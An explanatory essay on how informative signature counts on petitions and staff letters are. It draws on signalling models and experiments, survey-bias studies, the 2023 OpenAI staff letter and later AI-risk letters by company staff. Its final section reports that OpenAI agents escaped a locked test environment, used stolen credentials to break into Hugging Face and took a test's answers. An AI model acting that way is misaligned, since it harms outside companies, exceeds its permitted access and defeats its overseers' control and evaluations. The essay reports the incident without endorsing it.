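Suppose citizens are honest and send the message only if they saw a gold ball. Each gold ball multiplies the odds of the gold jar by 1.5, and each silver ball divides them by 1.5. The policy maker should then choose gold when she gets at least four messages. For a citizen who saw a silver ball, sending the message changes the outcome only if exactly three of the other four citizens send it. In that case the five balls are three gold and two silver, so the gold jar is 60% likely. She wants gold chosen if the gold jar is at least 13% likely, so she sends the message. Every other citizen can reason the same way, so all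 five send the message whatever they saw, and the policy maker learns nothing.

With 50,000 citizens, the policy maker would wait for more messages, but the reasoning would be the same. A citizen's message would matter only when the others had nearly convinced the policy maker, who is much harder to convince than she is. Better evidence does help. If each ball were right nine times in ten, three honest messages would be enough to convince the policy maker. A citizen with a silver ball could then change the outcome only when the others had split two against two. In that case her own ball would put the chance of gold at 10%, so she would stay silent.

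The same thing could happen in a company whose staff are much more willing than its chief executive to delay a product. If each employee has only weak evidence about the danger, even those whose evidence is reassuring may sign.

The difficulty arises because the policy maker decides what the count means after seeing it. If she could commit in advance to switching at a fixed number, the petition would work like an election, and elections usually combine scattered information well. Some parliaments make a promise of this kind, including the British parliament, which considers a petition for debate once 100,000 people have signed it. Ginzburg (2019), in *Slacktivism*, modelled such a system with a very large public, where signing took almost no effort. The right petitions succeeded only if individual information was precise enough, so a promise can't fully make up for poor evidence.

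### What players did with the jars

Battaglini and his co-authors ran the game with 177 people in a New York University laboratory and 721 online, in groups of five or fifty citizens. In the version above, 82% to 89% of citizens sent the message after seeing gold and 35% to 40% after seeing silver, depending on the setting, although the theory predicts that the color of a citizen's ball makes no difference to whether she sends it. When citizens' payoffs were close to the policy maker's, only 12% to 15% sent the message after seeing silver.

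People were therefore more honest than the theory predicts, as they usually are in experiments where sending a message costs nothing. But greater conflict made their messages less informative, and policy makers responded to them less. Online, greater conflict also made policy makers less likely to make the choice they would have made after seeing every ball. In the laboratory, that difference could have been due to chance. Policy makers facing fifty citizens came no closer to this fully informed choice than those facing five.

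The researchers then let citizens see the balls of everyone in their group of five before deciding whether to send the message. In theory this should help, because one silver ball divides the odds of gold by only 1.5, while five divide them by 7.6, which gives even a citizen who badly wants gold a reason to hold back. Citizens followed the majority of their group's balls more closely. Online, policy makers came closer to the fully informed choice, although with fifty citizens only one of two statistical tests found the improvement significant. In the laboratory they also came closer, but the improvement wasn't significant.

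Sharing evidence can reduce the number of separate judgments behind a signature count, because people who have seen the same evidence tend to act alike. If ten groups of five each act as one, fifty possible signatures reflect only ten separate judgments. The game also shared the balls automatically and truthfully, whereas employees can leave out evidence that doesn't suit them. Still, *Similarity of Information and Collective Action* (2024) identifies other cases in which turnout conveys nothing when people's evidence is independent but can be informative when their evidence is more alike.

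Outside the laboratory, people may take a count as a sign of strength. In *The effects of turnout at major climate protests on politically-interested bystanders*, Schieferdecker, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026) told Germans how many people had joined large climate demonstrations. Learning the turnout raised their opinion of what the movement could achieve but did not change their environmental attitudes or voting intentions.

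### Why a cost can make a signature worth more

Sending a message in the jar game had no cost. Ekmekci and Lauermann (2019), in *Information Aggregation in Large Protests*, added costs and noise to Battaglini's model. The costs include time and possible retaliation, and they are negative for people who enjoy taking part. In the 2024 version, people with high costs never sign, people with very low or negative costs always sign, and only those in between sign according to what they know.

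Imagine a company of 1,000 where 750 people never sign, 50 always sign, and 200 sign only if their own evidence indicates that a product is dangerous. That evidence is right 70% of the time. If the product is dangerous, about 140 of the 200 sign, for a total of 190. If it is safe, about 60 of them sign, for a total of 110.

The actual total also varies for reasons that have nothing to do with the product. In the model, a random number of activists join whatever they know, so the total follows a bell curve around one average or the other. Ekmekci and Lauermann measure how informative the turnout is by

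p = (average if dangerous − average if safe) / standard deviation

If the standard deviation is 20 signatures, p is 4, and a chief executive who uses 150 names as her cutoff will be wrong roughly 2% of the time. If the standard deviation is 80 signatures, p is 1 and she will be wrong 31% of the time. Organizers can count the names on a staff letter exactly, so most of the noise comes from not knowing why people signed.

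A petition can reveal more when signing costs something. In the jar game, citizens with silver balls sent messages because doing so was free, though they had less to gain from it than citizens with gold balls. If a message is worth 80 cents to a citizen with a gold ball and 30 cents to one with a silver ball, a 50-cent fee will stop only the second. Ekmekci and Lauermann prove that when individual evidence is weak and the two sides weigh mistakes very differently, an almost costless petition conveys almost nothing. Substantial costs can then make it informative, if there isn't too much noise. When evidence is strong or the two sides' interests are close, people would sign honestly for free, and costs only keep informed people away.

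Staff who care more about the outcome sign more readily, just as they would if signing had less of a personal downside. Signatures from a staff desperate for a delay may therefore be less convincing than signatures from a moderately worried one, because desperate staff would sign on almost any evidence. Pressure from a manager to sign also makes the signature count less informative, because more people then sign regardless of the evidence.

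### How the information can collapse

In this model, people sign partly in the hope of changing the decision. If a chief executive learns little from the count, she will seldom act on it, so informed employees have less reason to sign, and the count then tells her even less. When costs are spread evenly across the staff, Ekmekci and Lauermann reduce this circle to one equation:

p = K × φ(κ), where κ = (ln B) / p − p / 2

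B is the burden of proof, the factor by which the odds must rise before the decision maker changes her mind. κ is the number of standard deviations by which the total needed to change her mind exceeds the average total for a dangerous product, and φ is the height of the bell curve at that point. K rises when the staff care more or have better evidence, and falls with the square of the noise.

An example with invented numbers shows how sensitive the result is. A product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each employee's evidence is right 70% of the time. The chief executive will delay the product only if she is 80% sure it is dangerous, so B is 4. Half of the 1,000 employees would enjoy signing for its own sake. If the standard deviation is 50 signatures and K is 3.6, the equation gives p = 1.35. About 660 people sign if the product is dangerous and 593 if it is safe, and the chief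 executive delays the product if more than about 678 people sign.

If the standard deviation rises from 50 to 51, K falls to 3.46 and the equation no longer has a solution. The total then averages 500 whether or not the product is dangerous, and she ignores it. Even at 50, the same outcome can persist if all the staff expect her to ignore them.

Real employees don't calculate this exactly, and the players in the jar game stayed partly honest when the theory predicted they wouldn't, so a real letter would probably lose its information more gradually. But a chief executive who visibly ignores one letter may make the next one less informative, because some of the people who know most will stop bothering to sign.

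### Two letters in an invented company

The models concern what signers know about the world. An outsider who wants to know what staff think faces a similar problem, but must infer private support instead of private evidence. In the invented company below, either 80% or 40% of employees privately support a letter. In one version, their managers press them to sign, and in the other, signing could damage their careers.

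| | Pressure to sign | Signing is costly |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters who sign | 98% | 8% |
| Others who sign | 90% | 0.5% |
| Staff who sign, if 80% support the letter | 96.4% | 6.5% |
| Staff who sign, if 40% support it | 93.2% | 3.5% |
| Signers who are genuine supporters, if 80% support it | 81% | 98% |
| Signers who are genuine supporters, if 40% support it | 42% | 91% |

When staff are pressured to sign, halving private support lowers the share who sign by only about three percentage points, and the signers have much the same opinions as the whole staff. When people stand to suffer for signing, few sign, but more than nine in ten of those who do privately support what they signed.

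We can infer much less about non-signers from the letter that is risky to sign. Even among supporters, 92% don't sign, so non-signers have nearly the same mix of opinions as the whole company. Among non-signers, 79% support the letter if overall support is 80%, and 38% do if it is 40%. An executive who dismisses the letter because "93% of staff didn't sign" is counting most of its supporters as opponents.

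An outsider who knew the signing rates exactly could estimate the level of support fairly well from either letter. In a company of 1,000, the pressured letter would have about 964 or 932 names, depending on the level of support, and the letter that is risky to sign would have about 65 or 35. Chance would typically change these totals by only six to eight names.

But outsiders don't know the signing rates. Suppose the share of non-supporters who give in to pressure could be anywhere from 85% to 95%. The pressured letter would then get between 954 and 974 names if support is 80%, and between 902 and 962 if it is 40%, so a total of 960 fits both. For the letter that is risky to sign, suppose between 4% and 16% of supporters would take the risk. It would get 33 to 129 names with 80% support and 19 to 67 with 40%, so a total of 60 also fits both. By Bayes' rule, a total that is about equally likely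 at either level of support should hardly change anyone's estimate of support.

Signatures on the letter that is personally risky to sign are still good evidence of the signers' own views. Across the whole range of signing rates, at least 84% of signers are genuine supporters, as long as few non-supporters sign. Estimating total support would still be a problem in a larger company. With 100,000 employees, chance would hardly matter, but signing rates would be just as uncertain.

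### The same problem in surveys

Surveys have this problem too, because the people who answer may differ from those who don't. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official American records of first Covid-19 vaccinations. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week was 17 percentage points too high, while a carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was off by 4 points. The researchers calculated that the Facebook survey's estimate could be no more accurate than one from a random sample of ten people.

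*Big data, big problems* (2021), by the team behind the Facebook survey, objects that this calculation also picks up false answers, and that no single number can show whether a survey suits every purpose. A survey with a steady bias can still show a trend, and so might two letters a year apart, but only if they circulated under the same conditions. But the Facebook survey's error had grown from a few points in January to 17 in May.

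Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, found a similar loss in a 60,000-person survey on the 2024 American presidential election. Before weighting, the state samples ranged from 85 to 4,222 people, but each gave no more information about Donald Trump's vote than a random sample of 12 to 22 people would. Chooi then corrected the estimates using the bias in the same survey in 2016, which cut the typical error from 13 percentage points to 5. Correcting the signature count on a staff letter this way would require an earlier letter at the same company and a secret ballot on the same question, and few companies have both.

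Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, propose that pollsters report a margin that allows for what nonrespondents might think. Chooi notes that this margin was about 49% for one poll with a reported margin of about 3%. The margin for the costly letter would be about as wide. If 6.5% of staff sign and an outsider assumes nothing about the rest, true support could be anywhere from 6.5% to 100%.

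### Questions to ask about a letter

Outsiders can't observe signing rates, but they can often find out what would affect them, starting with what employees risked by signing or refusing. These risks may differ within a company. A signature from someone whose manager opposes the letter is better evidence of belief than one from someone whose manager wrote it, so a breakdown by team can be more informative than the total.

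A signature count can also depend on whether people could see the earlier names, since a visible count can attract signers or put them off. *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements* reports field experiments in Germany in which supporters of a left-leaning movement became more willing to protest as their own side's expected turnout grew, while supporters of a right-leaning movement became less willing. If organizers record when each person signed and when the names became visible, outsiders can compare signing before and after that point.

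A signature count means little without the number of people who could have signed. Three hundred signatures might represent 75% of a company's 400 researchers or 7.5% of its 4,000 employees. Some of those employees may never have received the letter, so their missing signatures don't show that they declined to sign. If the organizers accepted signatures from former staff, those names don't belong in a percentage of current staff.

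The wording limits what the signatures can show. Far more people would sign a statement that safety should come first than a demand to postpone a particular product by six months, and nobody can tell how many signers of the broad statement would support the narrower demand. A broad statement may also have less effect. *Loud and Clear* (2017), a study of protest and the US Congress, argues that protests are more likely to influence policy when they have a focused message. Sometimes the only way to learn what signers meant is to ask them, as Struckman and Kupiec did in *Why They're Worried* (2023) with early signatories of a public letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development.

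Finally, the people who don't sign can also reveal opinion. *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures* (Lohmann, 1995) lets abstentions as well as actions inform the policymaker. In the invented company under pressure, 36 people refuse to sign if support is 80%, and 68 refuse if it is 40%. In the second case, 932 people sign, but 60 of the 68 who refuse don't support the letter. Talking privately with a few of those who refused could reveal more than the 932 signatures. When signing is risky, the absence of a whole group can reveal much more than the absence of one person. If none of the testers sign a letter saying that a product needs more testing, they may disagree with it or have more to fear than their colleagues.

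The lack of a rival letter is weak evidence that everyone agrees. Ekmekci and Lauermann also modelled two competing petitions and found that often only one attracts informative signatures. They point out that people often hold large protests against new airports and highways but rarely in favour of them. Employees who are content with a company's plans have little reason to write a letter about it.

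## The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying little more than that he had not been "consistently candid". The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company and was supposed to put the public good ahead of profit. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, quit in protest. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that by Monday OpenAI had a new chief executive, who promised to investigate the dismissal, and that Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, had announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. Hundreds of OpenAI's staff then threatened to follow them unless the whole board resigned and Altman came back.

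The directors had more against Altman than they told the staff. One of them, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof of alleged* (2026). He testified about this in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In a 52-page document, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe artificial general intelligence. The board relied partly on this document when it voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026). Five days later the board, including Sutskever, voted to reinstate him.

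### From 500 names to 747

The letter gained most of its signatures within about a day. An early version had 505 names. Gulf News reported as many as 500 signers among 770 employees, while Tech.co's *Microsoft Hires Sam Altman, OpenAI Workers Threaten to Follow* reported about 500 out of 700. The Decoder (2023) cited a count of about 650 from Lilian Weng, an OpenAI employee, and later raised it to 730. A Fortune (2023) article timestamped Monday evening reported more than 700. The final column below assumes a staff of 770 throughout.

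| Source | Time of the count | Signed | Not signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf News | Monday 20 November, hour unknown | about 500 | about 270 |
| The Decoder | Monday, hour unknown | about 650 | about 120 |
| Fortune | Monday, 6:43 p.m. in New York | more than 700 | fewer than 70 |
| The Decoder, updated | hour unknown | 730 | 40 |
| The Irish Times | Tuesday 21 November | 747 | 23 |

Fear of standing out better explains the last hundred signatures than the first 500, because a missing name was far more conspicuous among 40 non-signers than among 270. The first 500 signers were already 65% of the staff. However, some early signers may have guessed that nearly everyone would sign, and a manager who asks for a signature in person can put pressure on someone even in the first hour.

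The counts are too rough to show whether a growing total attracted more signers. Part of Monday's rise probably came from people waking up and finding the letter. By 7:45 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, Sutskever had publicly joined the threat to quit, judging by the timestamp on *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023).

### The board's silence and the fear of collapse

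Staff had an obvious reason to be angry. The board had fired their chief executive and removed the company's president from the board without explaining what either had done. In the letter, staff complained that this process had "jeopardized all of this work and undermined our mission and company". They also wrote that the board had told OpenAI's leaders that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

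The directors told almost nobody except their lawyers before the dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the four who voted for it, said on The TED AI Show in 2024 that they expected Altman to do everything in his power to undermine them if he found out. This may explain why they gave no warning, but not why they told staff so little afterwards. An employee who had never seen Sutskever's document could sincerely conclude that the board had acted recklessly.

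The threat to the company was also real, partly because of the letter. An employee who might have been content to work under a new chief executive had little reason to stay once 700 colleagues had threatened to leave. According to Toner, people inside OpenAI heard very early that the only two options were Altman's immediate return with a new board of his choosing or the destruction of the company. She said there were other options. The eventual settlement matched neither of the two that employees had heard.

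Sutskever testified that after the dismissal the remaining directors met with Anthropic, a rival AI company, to discuss a proposed merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Reuters reported that he was "not excited" about the proposal. There was no letter for staff who wanted a stable OpenAI under someone other than Altman.

### The risk of refusing

Altman was likely to have power over his colleagues' working lives whatever the board did. He would run OpenAI if he returned, and most of the staff were threatening to join him at Microsoft if he didn't. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the Monday that he would back Altman in either place, according to The Irish Times. An employee who refused to sign could expect to avoid Altman's influence only if the board won and OpenAI survived without him, and each new signature made that less likely.

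Signing was comparatively safe. Microsoft had offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, and Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, promised to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, Fortune reported. Investors were still trying to bring Altman back, and Microsoft had signalled that it wouldn't object, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. So staff had good reason to hope they would never have to carry out their threat.

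People could see who had signed. Another Fortune (2023) article named some of OpenAI's top executives among the signers, including Sutskever and Mira Murati, who had been interim chief executive at the start of the crisis. An employee who declined to sign would therefore be refusing to join some of the company's own leaders.

Toner said that Altman had retaliated against some staff for past criticism and that they "were really afraid of what might happen to them". The letter helped to end her time on the board, so she had a motive to play down the support it showed. But Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* summarizes Business Insider interviews in which some employees also described pressure to sign, though it doesn't identify who applied that pressure. On an online forum, someone who knew several reluctant signers guessed that such signers were a minority,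 but added that people who had signed out of fear would be unlikely to admit it to anyone they didn't know well.

Altman and Brockman may have lobbied staff themselves. Tasha McCauley, another director, testified that the board heard reports of the two men calling employees and saying "There's been an evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra. Her evidence is second-hand. If the calls happened, they could have persuaded employees that the board was in the wrong, and they would also have shown employees which side the two men wanted them to take.

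Employees began showing support publicly before the letter. Most of the staff posted hearts on the Saturday night, according to SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*, and many later posted the same sentence, "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Almost anyone could agree with it, as with the praise of art and peace in the Anticharter, and it didn't mention Altman. Some employees rarely post anything, so staying silent online was less conspicuous than leaving a gap on a staff list. The posts are therefore slightly better evidence of real feeling than the late signatures, although the feeling may have been mostly for colleagues.

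### The share sale

Many employees were about to become rich by selling their shares. The investment firm Thrive Capital, possibly with other investors, had offered to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to close at the beginning of December, and nobody had been paid yet. Fortune judged the deal "as good as dead" unless Altman returned.

OpenAI's base salaries typically started at $300,000, with equity worth about $2 million over four years and much more for some employees, according to Sohail's summary. After two years, an employee would have earned about $1 million of that equity, not counting any rise in its value. SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft to compensate key staff who moved, with packages of more than $10 million for people who had been at OpenAI for several years. But one employee told Business Insider that Microsoft was unlikely to pay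 for lost equity, and Microsoft's promise to match compensation was only verbal at that point. Financially, Altman's return was much better for employees than following him to Microsoft.

This fits the Business Insider interviews, in which employees described the threat to move as a bluff. One said nobody wanted to work at Microsoft, which they considered the slowest of the big technology companies. A signature was not legally binding, so it is poor evidence that the signer would have resigned.

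The sale gave nearly everyone a reason to hope that the letter would succeed, but it explains less well why the 700th person signed. By then her signature could hardly affect the board's decision, and if Altman came back she could sell her shares whether or not she had signed. In Kuran's model, her intrinsic payoff from signing was close to zero. The money could still have influenced her through other people, because refusing to sign is harder when colleagues think the letter will save their fortunes.

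The sale continued despite the crisis. The writer Gwern lists a 2023 headline reporting that OpenAI gave employees an extra month to decide whether to take part.

### The people who didn't sign

An OpenAI paper on using AI to explain the inner workings of AI models had ten authors, one of whom had left the company. Some forum users checked the list of signatures and found that five of the other nine had signed, when about 90% of all staff had. The paper's subject is closely related to AI safety, so the low figure might be a sign that safety researchers were less willing to support Altman.

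If each of the nine authors had independently had a 90% chance of signing, five or fewer would have signed only about once in 120 times. But a company of 770 people contains many small groups, and observers tend to notice the unusual ones. Among 50 groups of nine, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one would have so few signers. The authors also worked together, so they may have influenced one another. Some of the four who hadn't signed may have done so later, as the list grew to 747.

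A missing name didn't necessarily mean support for the board either. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher and one of the authors whose names were missing, had publicly said that the board should resign, which was the letter's main demand. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the same team, never signed. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #8*, he too thought the board should go, but objected that the letter didn't require the new board to be independent.

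OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024, saying that he had leaked information. He says the company told him that it would have given him only a warning if he hadn't shared a memo about its poor security with the board. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports his claim that a lawyer had also asked him whether he and his team were loyal to the company and what he had been doing during the board crisis. If he is right about those questions, people at OpenAI still cared months later about what employees had done in November. His case doesn't show that refusing to sign led to his dismissal, because the security memo is enough to explain it.

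Mowshowitz argued that a 95% approval figure is meaningless if everyone who refuses to sign suffers for it. That goes too far for this letter, because about 500 people signed while they could still have stayed unnoticed among the 270 who hadn't. The argument applies much better to the signatures added as the count rose from 730 to 747.

### What the signers said later

Sutskever's signature is the best-documented case of someone signing for a reason that others could easily misread. On the Monday, he posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Brockman later discussed the post in an interview published by Farnam Street, which describes the post as the moment that "changed everything". Employees who didn't know why the board had acted could now see that one of the four directors responsible had switched sides, and could reasonably infer that the evidence against Altman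 was weak.

In court, Sutskever gave a different reason for switching, saying he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial* reports that he expected OpenAI to collapse if he didn't change sides. He called his reversal "a Hail Mary". He didn't withdraw his accusations against Altman, and he still described Altman's conduct as "not conducive to any grand goal". Anyone who had signed because they thought Sutskever had changed his mind about the evidence would have been mistaken about why he signed.

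His signature was probably not preference falsification. If he preferred bringing Altman back over letting OpenAI collapse, he would have supported the same demand in a secret ballot. His public regret is harder to interpret, because he may have regretted the damage to the company without thinking he had been wrong about Altman.

Sutskever was speaking two and a half years later, when his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, so it is hard to separate fear for the company from fear for his own wealth. But his explanation fits what he said in 2023, when he wanted the team reunited. The trial didn't settle why employees signed the letter. It ended in a verdict for OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

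Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI during the crisis, testified that she was concerned that the settlement's new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones, Piedmont Exedra reported. An employee who shared her concern could still have signed the letter without opposing caution, because a collapse of the company would have broken up its safety teams too.

A former employee who signed the letter told a journalist that many colleagues "didn't really trust Sam even back then" but saw the choice as signing or letting the company die. The former employee also remembered many conversations, on Slack and elsewhere, about what the crisis meant for the share sale. One person told Business Insider that Altman wasn't the best chief executive, but that millions of dollars were at stake.

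These accounts come from a few people, most of them anonymous, and reporters may hear more from former employees who are unhappy with the company. However, OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements gave some departing employees a financial reason to keep quiet. The interviews establish that some people signed without trusting Altman, but not how many.

### How much of the support was real

A coalition of nonprofits suggested that OpenAI employees backed Altman because of their financial stakes. In May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers disputed this in a letter to California's attorney general, who had the power to block the company's planned restructuring. The lawyers described the suggestion as an accusation that staff support was a "cash grab" driven solely by money, and said there was "zero support for that outrageous claim".

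They were right that money wasn't the only motive. Even the former employee who called their denial "a blatant lie" said many signers didn't want the company to die. But that doesn't show the share sale was unimportant, and the same employee's account suggests it mattered a great deal.

Many signers probably also supported Altman sincerely. Brockman quit before the letter existed, and most of the staff had posted heart emojis by the Saturday night. OpenAI had become the most prominent AI company in the world under Altman, and he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he still approved every hire. People he had chosen, and who were enjoying the company's success, had reasons other than fear to want him back.

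Anger, affection, money and fear for the company all gave staff honest reasons to prefer Altman's return to OpenAI's collapse. Together, these reasons can explain why a large majority signed, even if nobody falsified their preferences. Social pressure probably helped turn that majority into 97% by bringing in people who would otherwise have abstained or who objected to the letter's terms. If most employees had been content to see OpenAI break up, it would be very hard to explain how the letter reached 500 names so quickly.

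The same total is much weaker evidence of how many employees trusted Altman. Suppose that 98% of those who trusted him would have signed, and that 95% of those who didn't trust him would have signed too, because they also feared a collapse. About 750 of the 770 employees would then sign if 80% of them trusted him, and about 741 if only 40% did. The real total of 747 falls between these two figures, and a few people being on holiday could account for the whole difference between them.

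The letter is even weaker evidence of what staff thought about the dispute over risk. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, so that the directors couldn't tell how well those processes worked. Staff had not heard that accusation from the board when they signed. The seven hundred signers could have been right that the company was in danger of collapsing without having any view on whether Altman had misled the board about safety.

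## Letters on AI risk by company staff, 2024 to 2026

The 2023 OpenAI letter was about who should run the company. Over the next three years, staff at AI companies signed three prominent letters about the technology's dangers and uses. None was signed by anywhere near the 97% of staff who had signed the OpenAI letter, and the organizers made different choices about who could sign, who could stay anonymous and how much the text committed signers to.

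| | Right to warn, June 2024 | We Will Not Be Divided, February 2026 | Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | Current and former staff, mostly of OpenAI | Staff of Google and OpenAI | Staff of many AI companies |
| Number | 13 | More than 200 at first, later nearly 1,000 | 1,134 on launch day, later 1,324 |
| Names withheld | 6 of 13 | About half of the first 450 | 267 of the first 1,134 |
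| Aimed at | AI companies | The signers' own employers | The US government |
| Request | Protection for staff who criticize a company over risk | Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | An international effort to build tools for pacing AI |

### Thirteen people ask for a right to warn

The signers of the June 2024 letter asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid staff to criticize them over risk, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, which Mowshowitz discussed in *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, had caused a scandal a few weeks earlier.

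Seven signers gave their names, and only one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, still worked for a leading AI company. The other six stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. This pattern is consistent with the people who had the most to lose hiding their names. Because signing was risky, the thirteen probably meant what they signed, but so few signatures are very weak evidence of how many colleagues agreed. Anonymity may have only partly protected the four at OpenAI, since a manager who had heard the same complaints in a meeting could guess who had signed.

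Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described a familiar sequence behind such letters. Executives back a safety team, then lose enthusiasm and gradually cut its funding. Some of its members speak out, and the company breaks up the team and says its work is now everyone's responsibility. Employees who still hope to influence the company from inside have good reason not to sign, so the signers of a letter like the one in 2024 will tend to be people who have left or are about to leave.

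Signing didn't shut everyone out of the industry. Nanda and two of the former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, also signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026. Its list of signers gives Anthropic as Saunders and Ziegler's employer. But the list couldn't have included anyone who had failed to find another job at an AI company.

### Finding out where a rival's staff stand

In February 2026 the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI over military use of their AI. Anthropic had refused to let its technology be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter of solidarity, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). In the letter, titled "We Will Not Be Divided", they argued that pressure on each company "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

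The letter was an attempt to correct second-order beliefs. Google's managers might accept the Pentagon's terms because they expect OpenAI to accept them, and OpenAI's managers might expect the same of Google. If a Google engineer can show her managers that hundreds of OpenAI employees object too, she can argue that refusing wouldn't just hand the work to a rival. But her argument is incomplete, because engineers don't negotiate contracts, and OpenAI's executives could read the names of four hundred of their own employees and still sign with the Pentagon.

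This kind of letter can work without names, because an employee at one company mainly needs to know how many people at the other company object. About half of the first 450 signers withheld their names. They had reason to be cautious. In a study of activism by tech workers, Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta notes that large technology companies have increased retaliation against such workers and have begun writing contracts that the companies cannot cancel under staff pressure.

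A signature is verified and anonymous when the organizers have checked the signer's employer but don't publish the signer's name. The organizers of "We Will Not Be Divided" checked where signers worked and had a procedure for deleting personal details. They also admitted some errors.

It is hard for organizers to verify signers' identities and also delete the evidence of who they are. An organizer can send a confirmation link to a signer's work address, but the employer's mail system may keep a record of it. A photograph of a staff badge avoids that record but would expose the signer if it leaked. Deleting the photograph protects the signer, but nobody can then recheck a doubtful name, so outsiders have to take the organizers' word for the anonymous signatures.

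Some mistakes in checking signatures also do more harm than others. If ten of 225 anonymous signers turned out to be impostors, the total would fall from 450 to 440 and nobody would read the letter differently. If the name of one person who had asked for anonymity were published, that person could lose their job and many others could be frightened off.

TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reported that the total later approached a thousand, even after the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for its refusal. The designation may have made the dispute seem more important without making it much more dangerous for staff at other companies to sign, because it punished a company and not individual signers. Publicity would also have brought the letter to people who hadn't seen it.

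### Eleven hundred names on the first day

*Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but it didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

Only part of how the organizers collected the names is public. Bloomberg first reported that the letter was circulating, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported it, according to the Reuters report in Allwork.Space's *More Than 1100 Tech Workers Urge U.S. To Back Global Effort* (2026). The day after the launch, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). At least one company's management was therefore involved before the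 public saw the text, which makes the letter quite unlike a staff revolt.

A copy of the site from launch day, 28 July, lists 1,134 signers. Mowshowitz gave the total as 1,224 a day later, and Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* put it at more than 1,290 that Thursday. By 2 August it was 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. About 86% of these people had signed by the end of launch day, and most of them had probably decided before they could see a public list, though organizers or friends may have told them privately who else was signing.

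In the three days after launch day, about 90, 70 and then 30 more people signed the letter. If the visible number of signatures had been driving a cascade, signing would more likely have sped up at first. A cascade could still have happened earlier, while the letter was circulating privately.

Outsiders can't check for a signing cascade, because the names aren't listed in the order people signed. The site initially shows twenty signers, starting with chief scientists, company founders and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Further down the launch-day copy, names from different companies alternate for a long stretch, and nearly all the anonymous signers come at the end. The organizers also had some influence over how signers were listed. An OpenAI employee known online as roon said he signed with his real name, but the organizers thought his pseudonym was "cooler".

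Mowshowitz inferred from the many senior signers that the organizers had focused on senior staff. If junior employees knew early that their chief scientist had signed, some may have taken his name as permission to sign and others as evidence that the letter was right. The published list doesn't show which effect his name had.

The signers also differ widely in how much they know about the risk. They include people who train models, recruiters, account executives, a consultant, and a researcher at the nonprofit EleutherAI. Signatures from recruiters and researchers are equally good evidence of what staff think, but a researcher's signature is better evidence about the danger.

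By the end of launch day, 70 people, about 6% of the signers, had left public comments. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the early stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that AI models were doing more of his team's work every month, including designing experiments, and had greatly sped up its progress. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team there, wrote that safety teams had to "sprint" every few months to prevent new risks. Comments like these give readers some of the private evidence that a signature alone leaves out. But the commenters were self-selected and knew that their employers could read what they wrote.

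### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July, a week before the launch, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two models used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and took the answers to a cybersecurity test they were working on. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and reported it to the police days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

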